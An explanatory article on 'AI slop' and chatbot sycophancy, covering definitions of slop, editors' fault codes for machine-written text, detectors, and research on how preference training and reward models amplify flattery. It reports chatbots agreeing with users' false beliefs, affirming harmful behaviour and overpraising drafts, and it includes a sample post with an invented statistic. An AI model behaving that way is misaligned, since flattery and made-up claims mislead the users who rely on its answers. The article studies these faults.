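# AI-generated sycophantic and low-quality writing online: how it is identified and why it spreads

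## What "AI slop" and "sycophancy" mean

AI slop is low-quality content that people make with generative AI, usually in quantity. It includes images, videos and music, but much of the annoyance is about text, such as blog posts, product pages, LinkedIn updates and comments that read smoothly but contain little. Readers often add that such writing flatters. Researchers use the word sycophancy for a related fault in chatbots, the tendency to tell users what pleases them even when that means being less accurate or candid.

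A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Prediction alone does not make a good assistant, so developers add preference training. They show human or automated judges several answers to a request and adjust the model towards the answers the judges choose. The judges usually choose good answers, but when they prefer a flattering answer to a better one, this training can teach the model to flatter.

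Content platforms such as Facebook, LinkedIn and YouTube distribute material that their users supply. Most make most of their money from advertising, so they earn more when people spend more time on them. They rank posts largely by engagement, meaning clicks, reading time, reactions, comments and shares, and some give popular posters a share of the revenue. Producing large amounts of text for a platform used to take hours of work, but users can now generate it with a prompt.

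Who wrote a text doesn't determine how good it is. Machine-written text comes entirely from a language model, while AI-assisted text comes from a person who let a model substantially edit or extend it. Either kind can be excellent, and people also write worthless prose without AI.

### How the word spread

According to Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025), "slop" meant soft mud in the 1700s and food waste in the 1800s, and later came to mean rubbish in general. *First came 'spam'. Now, with AI, we've got 'slop'* (2024), a New York Times article that also ran in The Star, traced the AI sense to reactions against the image generators of 2022 and found it in use on message boards such as 4chan and Hacker News and in YouTube comments. In *Word: Slop*, O'Toole (2024) collected early printed examples for the American Dialect Society's mailing list, including a January 2024 Rolling Stone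 article that described "synthetic information" as the fancy term for AI-generated slop.

The word "slop" became popular in May 2024. On 6 May a poster on X called deepfates predicted that it would become to AI content what "spam" is to email. Two days later the software developer Simon Willison took up the comparison in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (Willison, 2024). He wrote that not all AI-generated content is slop, but that the word fits whatever is "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". That month Google began placing AI-written answers above its US search results, and one of them suggested adding nontoxic glue to pizza to hold the cheese on.

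In 2024, the linguist Adam Aleksic told the Times that "slop" had yet to reach a broad audience. Willison's *Voting opens for Oxford Word of the Year 2024* records that Oxford had shortlisted the term by the end of that year, with a definition that mentioned "indiscriminate or intrusive" sharing. It lost to "brain rot". Merriam-Webster chose "slop" as its word of the year in December 2025. The American Dialect Society, which had nominated "AI slop" a year earlier, chose "slop" on 9 January 2026 in a vote at a meeting of more than three hundred people. *2025 Word of the Year is "slop"* (Zimmer, 2026) reports that "slop" could by then stand without "AI", and that speakers were forming new words from it, such as "friend slop" and "slopification".

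### Four definitions and one leadership post

Suppose a manager asks a chatbot for a LinkedIn post about leadership and publishes the result unedited within a minute. The post is 500 words long and has no grammatical errors. It says that great leaders listen and that trust takes time to build, but it mentions no person, decision or event.

Merriam-Webster defines slop as "digital content of low quality" that people produce "usually in quantity by means of artificial intelligence". The manager's post fits this definition if empty writing counts as low quality, though a reader who equates quality with polish might disagree. A single post can qualify because the definition includes the word "usually". The definition omits Willison's condition that nobody asked for the content.

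Willison (2026) quotes a rival definition from a Bluesky user called Neurotica, who applies "slop" to whatever takes people "more human effort to consume" than it took to produce. The manager's text qualifies because its five hundred words take about two minutes to read and took one to produce. Ordinary writing almost never qualifies, since people write far more slowly than they read. But the definition leaves out quality, so a correct and useful chatbot answer of the same length also counts as slop if the question took ten seconds to write. Neurotica was complaining about a coworker who disrespected the recipient's time by sending raw Gemini output, and the definition works better as a rule of manners than as a description of texts. People make the same complaint about "workslop", a term for AI-made office documents that, in the definition Willison (2025) quotes, look like good work but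 leave the receiver to interpret, correct or redo them.

In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) doubt that any definition can cleanly separate slop from other content. They offer three features that typical cases tend to share. Superficial competence means that the content has a polish that normally takes skill but lacks substance, craft or communicative intent. Asymmetric effort means that it took far less work to make than it would have without AI. Mass producibility means that it belongs to a system of production and distribution built to reach a mass audience. The leadership post is a very good example of the first two. It also meets the third, because such posts can be produced in bulk, whether or not this manager does so.

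The fourth definition, intended for policy, comes from a September 2026 draft by Silbey and Hartzog, two law professors at Boston University. *AI Slop* defines slop as the output of a probabilistic automated system, made with little exertion, that "asymmetrically burdens recipients and tends to degrade cultural domains". Exertion, burden and degradation all come in degrees, so a text can be more or less sloppy. The manager's exertion was negligible, and the burden fell on followers who searched the post for a point. Degradation is harder to pin on a single post, but thousands like it a day would make LinkedIn a poor place to learn how managers actually manage. How sloppy one text is therefore depends partly on what everyone else publishes.

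Silbey and Hartzog deliberately leave quality out of their definition of slop. HaystackID, a legal-technology company, explains in its account of their draft that a polished report nobody stands behind is therefore slop, but a clumsy first draft is not. Automated earthquake alerts are not slop either, because they improve the field they enter, even though they take no effort and recipients bear the consequences of errors.

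The definitions agree about the manager's post and come apart once the details change.

| Definition | Empty post, pasted in a minute | Equally empty, after three hours of prompting | Equally empty, typed by hand | Pasted in a minute, with a useful finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merriam-Webster | Slop | Slop | Not slop: no AI | Not slop |
| Effort (Neurotica) | Slop | Not slop | Not slop | Slop, by the letter |
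| Kommers and colleagues | Typical slop | Less typical | Outside the category: no AI | Less typical: it has substance |
| Silbey and Hartzog | Slop, in proportion to its spread | Less sloppy | Outside the category: no AI | Probably not slop: the field gains |

The education consultant Leon Furze polled his LinkedIn followers, mostly educators, about AI slop over three weeks. In the second poll, 54% said low effort was what made slop bad, while inaccuracy and deception drew 22% between them. Commenters then pointed out that people work hard on worthless things and write good notes quickly. Furze's *What is AI slop?* ends with a definition based on the effort "the reader believes" a text took. That is probably the most accurate account of how people use the word. It also means that readers can judge a careful writer who used a model and a lazy one who pasted its output in the same way.

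Specialists have not agreed on a definition of slop either. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026) reports no consensus among the 20 people whom Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together from AI and social media companies, universities, journalism and advocacy. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) found that yes-or-no judgements of whether a text is slop were somewhat subjective but correlated with qualities such as coherence and relevance.

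### Sycophancy, and three kinds of flattery

Nearly all the dictionary entries collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) describe sycophancy as insincere praise of powerful people to gain some advantage. Research on AI uses the word for similar behaviour without implying a motive. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the tendency of language models to excessively agree with, flatter or validate their users.

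A chatbot that correctly tells a user she is right is not being sycophantic, because the term covers only excessive agreement. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) draws the line where accommodating the user begins to damage what the paper calls epistemic integrity, roughly the answer's faithfulness to truth and evidence. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that chatbots in the study by Cheng and colleagues affirmed people's behaviour even when it was harmful or illegal.

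Agreement also differs from praise. A model agrees when it adopts the user's position, and it praises when it rates the position, the work or the person highly. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) separates praise for the person ("you are clearly gifted"), the process and the outcome, and finds that most excessive praise is for the outcome. Models often overstate the quality of users' work without changing their own positions.

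Readers who complain that AI writing is sycophantic often have something else in mind. The leadership post can illustrate three cases.

Before publishing, the manager asks the chatbot whether the draft is good, and it replies that the piece is insightful and ready to go. This is sycophancy in the research sense. The chatbot flatters its own user in private, and nobody can tell whether the praise is excessive without reading the draft.

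The post itself calls the manager's firm a visionary company that is transforming its industry. This is puffery, meaning praise or claims of importance that no stated fact supports. It flatters the subject of the text rather than the reader. Readers can often spot it from the text alone by checking whether any facts are given to support the praise.

A comment then appears under the post, thanking the manager for such a powerful reflection. A language model wrote it for the owner of another account, who may not have read the post. Furze counts machine-made LinkedIn comments like this among the most familiar slop. This case comes closest to the dictionary definition of a sycophant, because the person behind the comment hopes to gain something, usually attention.

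Experiments on chatbots and their users measure flattery in private conversations. They do not show how much puffery appears in published articles or how many admiring comments come from machines. Flattery is also not a reliable sign of slop. The advice about glue on pizza contained no flattery, and the chatbot's praise for the draft was not slop under Willison's original definition, because it answered a question.

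### Objections to the word

Some critics would rather drop the term. In *The term "AI slop" is sloppy*, Belshaw quotes at length and with approval the researcher Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who argues that the standard for what counts as slop keeps changing. Phone cameras, filters and automatic captions all made competent-looking content easier to produce, and nobody calls the results slop. He thinks someone who took GPT 5.4 back to 2019 could probably have become an award-winning writer, and that people devalued such prose once everybody could have it.

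This is a fair criticism of Kommers and colleagues, who measure effort against what the same output would have taken without AI, because that baseline changes. It is a weaker criticism of the effort definition and of Silbey and Hartzog, who compare the sender's work with the recipient's, because a reader's time is worth about as much as it was in 2019.

Horta Ribeiro also objects that people were mass-producing empty content long before generative AI. Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle* describes Grub Street, the London district where poor writers of the early 1700s produced pamphlets and sensational stories for whoever would pay. Samuel Johnson's 1755 dictionary records "grubstreet" as a name for any "mean production". The essay *notes on slop* adds newspaper filler and daytime talk shows, which exist because an outlet has space to fill. Whether any of this counts as slop depends on the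 definition. Merriam-Webster requires that AI produced it, while the American Dialect Society says only that generative AI is the most typical source. Generative AI has made empty content cheaper and faster to produce. A Grub Street writer needed hours for a pamphlet, and a printer had to pay for paper. A single empty page wastes a reader's time equally whoever wrote it, so the case for a separate word rests on the difference in cost and volume.

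Another risk is that "slop" becomes an insult for anything made with AI. Mantzarlis (2025), in *A tentative taxonomy of AI slop*, compares it with "fake news", which first meant invented headlines published for profit and later became a term politicians used to attack the press.

Kommers and colleagues accept the term "slop" but dispute the contempt it carries. They argue that people want more content than humans can supply, because many wants are too specific to justify anyone's labour. Their example is a child who would love a video of her father dancing in his underwear. They add that critics once dismissed Norman Rockwell's pictures as kitsch, but he now has a museum. Some people enjoy slop. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of online discussions, found it described as a guilty pleasure, as adorable and even as educational, alongside calls to block and boycott it.

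Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026), in *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, reply that the father video is a poor example of slop because it is private, whereas slop floods feeds, and because the child has a specific joke in mind, whereas slop supposedly lacks communicative intent. The first point is weaker than it looks, since Kommers and colleagues explicitly allow for personalised items that a system could mass-produce, but the second holds. Nishal and colleagues also doubt that demand for slop is spontaneous, given how hard platforms work to create it, and they note that the argument that "critics have been wrong before" could be used to defend spam just as well as kitsch.

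The argument that slop serves a social purpose is even weaker for writing. The textual examples Kommers and colleagues give are employees who generate banal deliverables, dictators who generate propaganda, and scientists who publish a string of incremental papers. In each case, slop serves the person who makes it. This partly explains why there is so much of it, but doesn't show that it benefits the people who have to read it.

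## What readers object to in such text

Complaints about machine-written prose often contradict each other. In *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026), some students said they recognise it by flowery words and over-detailed sentences, while others named plain words and short sentences. Some treated errors as evidence of AI, and others treated a lack of errors as evidence. AI images and videos are easier to fault. Reddit users in *Defective, Amplified, Contested* point to merged faces or an exit sign that reads "expror". A bad text may contain no such mistakes, so its critics have to explain what is wrong with sentences that look fine.

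Shaib and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to sort these complaints. They asked 19 specialists to define slop and list its characteristics. Nine worked in language technology or machine learning, five in writing, and the rest were engineers, linguists and a philosopher. Eight of the 19 had never heard "slop" used for AI output. The researchers condensed the answers into seven codes, or labels, that an editor can attach to a faulty passage.

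### Seven faults

The density and relevance codes concern how useful a text is. The density code applies to passages that spend many words on little information, such as an opening about today's fast-paced world that would suit any article. The relevance code applies to passages that don't serve the question or task. If a runner asks how to improve a marathon time, a reply that running is good for the heart is irrelevant, even though it is true and fluent.

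Factuality and bias concern the quality of the information. Factuality covers false, invented or misleading claims, such as a finding attributed to a Harvard researcher who doesn't exist. Bias covers both one-sided claims, such as that a year's economic policy was good for everyone, and texts with no point of view, such as a film review that reports the budget and the star rating without saying whether the film is any good. The specialists who raised bias mostly complained about the lack of a point of view.

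Structure, coherence and tone are matters of style. Structural problems include repetition and formulas, such as introducing an expert by name, job and university in every paragraph. Coherence problems arise when sentences share a topic but don't build on each other, as when a writer states that polar bears are mammals, ice cream melts in warm weather and Arctic ice is melting. Tone problems include unnatural phrasing, wordiness, needless jargon and the wrong register, such as a travel blogger writing "the aforementioned destination".

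Nine of the 19 specialists objected to irrelevance, the most common complaint. Seven mentioned factual errors and seven mentioned repetition. One specialist, writing about slop by people, objected to the "brazen publishing" of text that wastes a reader's time, but would not call a first draft slop.

### How copy-editors applied the codes

Shaib and colleagues then hired professional copy-editors to look for faults in news articles and short answers to search queries. Some of the articles came from American publications. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro wrote others from the same headlines, in some cases under instructions to avoid sounding like AI. The answers, which averaged 55 words, were written by language models in response to real Bing searches. Five editors tried out the codes and discussed what they meant. Three of them, each with at least 15 years' experience, then read 71 articles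 and 41 answers each. They judged whether each text was slop overall, then highlighted and coded the faulty passages.

The editors mostly highlighted the same passages. The overlap between pairs of editors ranged from about 0.65 to 0.80, where 1 means that one editor marked everything the other did. These figures probably overstate the agreement a little, because the calculation doesn't correct for chance and counts a text as a perfect match when neither editor marked anything in it.

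The editors' verdicts showed little agreement beyond chance. Researchers often measure such agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. On the news articles, the three pairs of editors scored −0.15, 0.06 and 0.29. The editors called 34% of articles slop on average, and two people who each picked a random 34% would still agree on 55% of the articles. On Gwet's AC1, which depends less on how common a label is, the pairs scored between 0.12 and 0.42, which is still low.

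This combination is understandable because an editor can mark a passage by judging it alone, but to reach a verdict on the whole text has to add up faults of different kinds and decide how many are too many. The instructions also explicitly allowed editors to mark faults in a text without calling it slop. The three editors differed in how much they noticed or minded, with one marking an average of 3.7 passages per article and another marking 12.6.

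The three editors also weighed the faults differently. For one, problems with density, relevance, factuality and bias all predicted the verdict on a news article. For another, only density did, and for the third, none of the coded problems did so reliably. If an article had four padded paragraphs and two wrong dates, all three editors might highlight the same six places but could still reach different verdicts, depending on how much each minds padding.

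Across all texts, those with more marked passages were more likely to be judged slop (a correlation of 0.63). Every code helped to predict the verdict. Relevance, density and tone had the strongest effects, but these were too similar to rank. The predictors varied more by genre. For news, the significant ones were bias and problems of style and usefulness (coherence, tone, density and relevance). For search answers, they were factuality and structure. People who search for a fact want it to be right and easy to find, and a 55-word answer has little room for padding.

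A weakness of these results is that the editors judged whether each text was slop before they marked its faults, so they may have looked harder for faults in texts they had already called slop.

Tests of newer models suggest that usefulness is still a problem. In *DoGBench*, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) had AI agents update the user guides of real software projects, then audited 1,267 of the resulting edits. Only 6.1% contained fabricated content, but 36.6% had technical inaccuracies. The most common failure, at 45.5%, was an edit that looked plausible but left out something the reader needed to finish the task.

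### What professional writers change

Another way to find out what is wrong with a text is to have a good writer edit it. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) took paragraphs from sources such as New Yorker fiction and New York Times travel pieces and turned each into a writing instruction. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 wrote paragraphs from these instructions. Eight writers with creative-writing training edited 200 of these paragraphs and described each problem in their own words. The researchers merged the writers' labels, about 50 in all, into seven categories, which 18 writers used to make 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs.

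| Category | What the writers objected to | Share of edits, where among the four largest |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | "Seemed to amplify" where "amplified" would do | 28% |
| Poor sentence structure | Run-on sentences and missing transitions | 20% |
| Unnecessary or redundant exposition | Explaining what the reader can infer | 18% |
| Cliché | A realisation that settles "like a heavy blanket" | 17% |
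| Purple prose | Ornate language that conveys little | |
| Lack of specificity and detail | Generalities where a scene or fact belongs | |
| Tense inconsistency | Drifting between past and present | |

The models produced these faults even though the prompt told them to avoid clichés and ornamental language. The writers didn't know which model had written which paragraph, and their quality ratings didn't differ significantly between the three models.

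The writers also rated each paragraph before editing it. In highly rated paragraphs, they corrected less phrasing and removed fewer clichés, but they made about as many edits for redundant exposition and missing detail as in the others. Well-phrased paragraphs can therefore still be repetitive or lack detail. This may explain why people disagree about fluent but empty prose, because anyone who judges mainly by the sentences will find little to correct.

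The categories overlap, and writers used them differently. Three writers who edited the same 50 paragraphs agreed moderately on which passages to change, with an overlap of 0.57. All three objected to a description of numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". Two called it a cliché and rewrote it differently, while the third called it redundant and deleted it. The list also reflects its source material, which was about four-fifths fiction. It has no category for false claims, which were among the best predictors of slop in search answers.

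These faults aren't built into machine writing either. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared imitations of 50 acclaimed authors by trained writers and language models, using judges who didn't know which were which. Expert judges preferred the human version in 82.7% of cases when the models worked from a prompt with examples, but preferred the AI version in 62% of cases after the researchers trained the models further on each author's complete works. The 131 lay judges preferred the AI writing in both conditions. Most of the evidence about what readers dislike comes from editors and trained writers, and this experiment suggests that many other people don't share their objections.

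### One paragraph, marked and rewritten

Suppose a manager moves a support team to a four-day week and asks a chatbot for a LinkedIn post about it, giving no further details. The chatbot might write this:

> In today's fast-paced world, flexible working matters more than ever. The modern weekend has its roots in the labour movements of the nineteenth century. Research shows that 87% of employees do their best work in a four-day week. Our own transition has benefited everyone. We listened more. We trusted more. We grew more. As a result, communication is key. The aforementioned learnings will continue to inform our journey.

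An editor using the codes of Shaib and colleagues could mark every sentence.

| Passage | Code | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| In today's fast-paced world… | Density | It would fit a post about any workplace |
| The modern weekend… | Relevance | The history has no bearing on this team |
| Research shows that 87%… | Factuality | The chatbot made up the figure |
| Our own transition has benefited everyone | Bias | It leaves out anyone who was worse off, such as customers who waited longer |
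| We listened more. We trusted more… | Structure | It repeats one pattern three times |
| As a result, communication is key | Coherence | Nothing before it leads to this conclusion |
| The aforementioned learnings… | Tone | It is too stiff for a personal post |

In real paragraphs, one sentence can receive several codes. For example, "Our own transition has benefited everyone" also has a density problem, since it doesn't say what the benefit was.

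Even if the manager cut "aforementioned" and varied the three short sentences, readers would still learn nothing about the four-day week from the paragraph. *Slop detection, not AI detection*, an essay by the developer of a checking tool called Slopcheck, makes the same point about a sentence that begins "Our new review process has dramatically improved the quality of our work". Toning down "dramatically improved" would not help, because the sentence would still omit what changed and how anyone measured quality. The essay recommends asking the writer for the missing facts and dropping the claim if there are none.

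With the facts, the post could read:

> In March we moved the eleven people on our support desk to a four-day week. Average reply times rose from three hours to five, and one customer left over it. Dana, who plans the rota, suggested staggering the days off, an idea I had turned down in February, and by June we were back to three hours.

This version is slightly shorter, and it includes a date, a loss, a person and a decision the manager regrets. Another manager could learn from it to stagger days off from the start. A language model could have written it, but only if the manager had supplied the facts. Specific detail makes a text more useful only if it is true. If the model had invented Dana and the lost customer, the paragraph would read just as well but be worse than the original, because readers might act on it.

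Some evidence suggests that models write better when the instruction supplies the content. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, gave several models either a 30-word instruction or one of 150 to 200 words that supplied most of the content. With short instructions, the models' median quality scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.6 out of 10. With long ones, the most recent models reached about 7. Creative-writing students who worked from the same detailed content scored 8.6. The researchers trained the scoring software on examples in which they set published human writing at 7.5 or 10, so part of the gap between models and people comes from the scoring method. This affects the comparison between short and long instructions less.

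### Whether software can judge slop

Platforms that want to filter slop would need software to recognise it. Existing detectors estimate whether a machine wrote a text, but judging whether the text is good is a different task and has so far been harder.

Shaib and colleagues first trained simple statistical models on countable features of the texts their editors had judged. They evaluated each model by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen slop text a higher score than a randomly chosen text that isn't slop. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect sorting yields 1. The best results were 0.64 and 0.68, both from models that used only syntactic features, such as the mix of parts of speech and the depth of the sentence structure. A filter this accurate would misorder about one pair in three. Relevance and coherence, which mattered a great deal to the editors, have no reliable automatic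 measure.

The researchers then gave three language models the editors' guide and had them label each text as slop or not. GPT-5 labeled 8% of the texts as slop, o3-mini 7% and DeepSeek-V3 3%, compared with about 35% for the human editors. GPT-5 caught only 12% of the texts that people had called slop. People agreed with 38% of its slop labels, hardly better than if it had picked texts at random.

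All three models were far more lenient than the editors. Their poor agreement with the editors proves little by itself, since the editors didn't agree with each other either, but that doesn't easily explain the leniency. The leniency also depended on what the researchers asked. When they asked GPT-5 about one code at a time, it marked 374 passages in a set of news articles where the editors had marked 135. On average, only 16% of the text it highlighted for a code matched the editors' highlights.

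Developers have since replaced these models, but several studies suggest that language models more generally tend to prefer machine-written text. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty and colleagues assembled 4,729 pairs of texts for which people had already chosen the better one. GPT-4o picked the same text in 40.9% of cases, below the 50% expected by chance. In one set that paired human with AI writing, it agreed with the experts only 7.5% of the time. OpenAI's later o3 reached 64.3% overall.

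Newer tests show the same preference. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but an automated judge built on the Qwen model rated them far below GPT-5.2's, at 310 points to 2,490 on a chess-style scale. The judge was fairly good at checking whether a review covered the expected papers and much worse at judging its discussion of them. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human judges who didn't know the source found stories by people and by AI largely indistinguishable in quality, while the AI judge strongly favoured the AI stories.

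Training on expert edits helps. Chakrabarty and colleagues used the corrections from their earlier study to build a reward model, which predicts which of two texts a judge would prefer. It matched people's preferences on 74.3% of the pairs, but on those judged by ordinary internet users it matched only 51%, so it has mostly learned the taste of trained writers. When Shaib and colleagues applied it to their news articles, its scores correlated more strongly with the number of faults the editors had marked (0.48) than with the editors' verdicts (0.25).

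*Science or Slop?* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. It defines specific defects in scientific papers and measures them across a whole paper. Human-written papers with fewer of these defects also received better ratings from human reviewers. Scientific papers are a favourable case because reviewers share fairly explicit standards for them, which the leadership posts on LinkedIn lack.

Surface features can be counted without a judge, but it isn't clear that the counts measure what readers object to. In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) scored 18 recent models on excess length, repeated openings, uniform paragraphs and stock constructions. When they varied the weights of these measures 500 times, the full ranking changed every time. Visitors to their website also picked the sloppier output from each pair they were shown. Their votes neither confirmed nor contradicted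 the ranking, because most of the spread in the votes could have arisen by chance even if all 18 models were equally sloppy.

Detectors cannot judge the quality of writing either. Roongta and colleagues ran 18 of their texts through Pangram, a commercial detector, which labelled every one 100% AI-generated. The labels were correct but didn't distinguish the better texts from the worse. Chakrabarty and colleagues had tested Pangram on pairs of texts, treating the one it rated more human-like as the better. This was nearly perfect on a set that paired human with AI writing, where people usually preferred the human text, but close to random when both texts were written by people or both by AI.

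## Why language models flatter and inflate

After its first round of training, a language model can only continue text. If someone asks it whether a draft is good, it may answer or make up another question. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it on example answers written by people or other models, and then by preference training, which uses judges' preferences between answers. Researchers looking for the source of flattery have mostly blamed preference training. It is partly responsible, because it can turn a slight preference for praise among the judges into a strong tendency to praise in the model.

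### From a judge's choice to a changed model

Suppose a manager asks a chatbot whether a weak LinkedIn draft is ready to publish. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which the model writes two answers to a request like this. One might point out that the draft contains no example, while the other might call it insightful and ready to publish. A judge picks the better answer, and developers collect many such choices on all kinds of requests.

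They then train a reward model, which gives each answer a score called its reward. The rewards have to predict the judges' choices, usually through the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

> probability that judges prefer A to B = exp(reward of A) / (exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B))

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 0.2 gives 55%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula.

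Finally, developers adjust the language model so that it writes answers with higher rewards. They subtract a penalty for leaving the original model, because the reward model is only reliable on answers similar to those it learned from, and because without a penalty the model might give the same few high-scoring answers every time. The goal is to maximise

> average reward − beta × distance from the original model

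The distance, known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers. Developers choose the number beta, and a small beta means a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

At the best compromise, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. This means that reward − beta × log(new probability / old probability) is the same for every answer, which rearranges to

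> new probability = old probability × exp(reward / beta) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the original model praises 20% of weak drafts and criticises the rest. Judges prefer the praise in 55% of pairs, so praise earns a reward 0.2 higher than criticism. If beta is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of praise by exp(0.2 / 0.1), which is about 7.4. The odds rise from 0.25 to about 1.85, so the model now praises 65% of weak drafts, more than three times as many as before, even though the judges were close to indifferent.

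The next table gives the rate of praise after training for other values, always starting from 20%.

| Pairs in which judges prefer praise | beta = 1 | beta = 0.1 | beta = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 52% | 21% | 36% | 55% |
| 55% | 23% | 65% | 93% |
| 60% | 27% | 94% | over 99% |

The example assumes that the answers are equally good in every other way. The critical answer is often more accurate, and if judges reward accuracy enough, the same arithmetic makes flattery rarer. Real training also only approximates the optimum. The result depends on the starting point too. If the original model had praised only 1% of weak drafts, the 55% preference would have raised that to 7%.

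Some developers skip the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed how to adjust a language model directly on the judged pairs. Their method has the same optimum as training with a reward model, so it can amplify a small preference in the same way.

### Whether judges and reward models favour flattery

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) published the first systematic study of sycophancy in released assistants, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, and also looked for its source in the judges' choices. They used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected which answer the judges chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Judges also rewarded truthfulness.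 No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, so the 55% in the example is realistic.

More recent data suggest that the preference for agreement varies by dataset. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how strongly answers in three datasets sided with the user. In the Anthropic dataset, the preferred answer sided with the user more than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on answers from competing models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. Some of this preference is harmless because the user was right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but annotators in Community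 Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

One possible reason is that people are more lenient towards flattery when they are its target. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that preference data produce more sycophantic models when the person who wrote the request also judges the answers. The Chatbot Arena result fits this, since its voters are real users. But it doesn't test the conjecture, because the datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions to judges.

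Shapira and colleagues also proved a general version of the argument above. Preference training makes a model agree with false beliefs more often when the original model's agreeing answers earn higher rewards than its correcting ones. To see how often this condition holds, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

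They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers led to more agreement with mistakes on the questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less on the others. So these reward models reward honesty on most questions, but reward agreement with mistakes on a large minority.

How well a correction is written also affects whether it is preferred to a flattering answer. Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It preferred a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the flattering answer 45% of the time. Human judges without internet access showed a similar pattern, and they preferred the truth less reliably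 as the misconceptions became harder.

### How reward models favour padding and vagueness

Machine-written text is often long and unspecific, which flattery doesn't explain. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness separately. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote them again to produce a matching version without it. In the vague version of an answer about the benefits of exercise, exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being", while the specific version describes how it lowers the risk of diabetes.

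The researchers collected 100 pairs for each feature and had three people judge each pair. They compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges. Across all features, the models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs.

| Feature | What the comparison found |
|---|---|
| Length | Models chose the padded answer in 60.1% of cases |
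| List structure | Models chose the list in 89.5% of cases, but people liked lists nearly as much |
| Jargon | Reward models disagreed with people on more than half the pairs |
| Vagueness | Reward models disagreed with people on more than half the pairs |
| Sycophancy | Reward models chose flattery about as often as people; the commercial models chose it in 75–85% of cases, people in about 50% |

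Vagueness and jargon closely match the density and tone faults that editors mark in slop. People in this experiment didn't want either, so people's preferences don't fully explain empty prose. Part of the problem arises before anyone adjusts the language model, because the reward model learns the judges' taste badly. In a sample of the data used to train these reward models, when only one answer contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. The reward models made this and similar tendencies much stronger. On the test pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

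Developers can correct some of these biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was marked as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. For sycophancy, it rose slightly, from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the models already favored flattering answers a little less than people did, and the training widened that gap.

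The commercial models' strong preference for flattery is a bigger concern because developers increasingly use language models as judges in training. The instructions given to these judges can make the problem worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained on 20 sets of criteria like these agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite of each value. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked those 20 values because they expected them to encourage flattery. Among randomly chosen values, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

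### Whether preference training is the main cause

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that most sycophancy was already present before preference training in three families of small open models. Developers had released a copy of each model after each stage of training, so the stages could be compared on tests of factual answers under pressure, opinions and personal advice. After training on example answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On the personal-advice test, Tülu 3 scored 47.5% after its first round of training, 74.5% after training on example answers and 73.7% after preference training.

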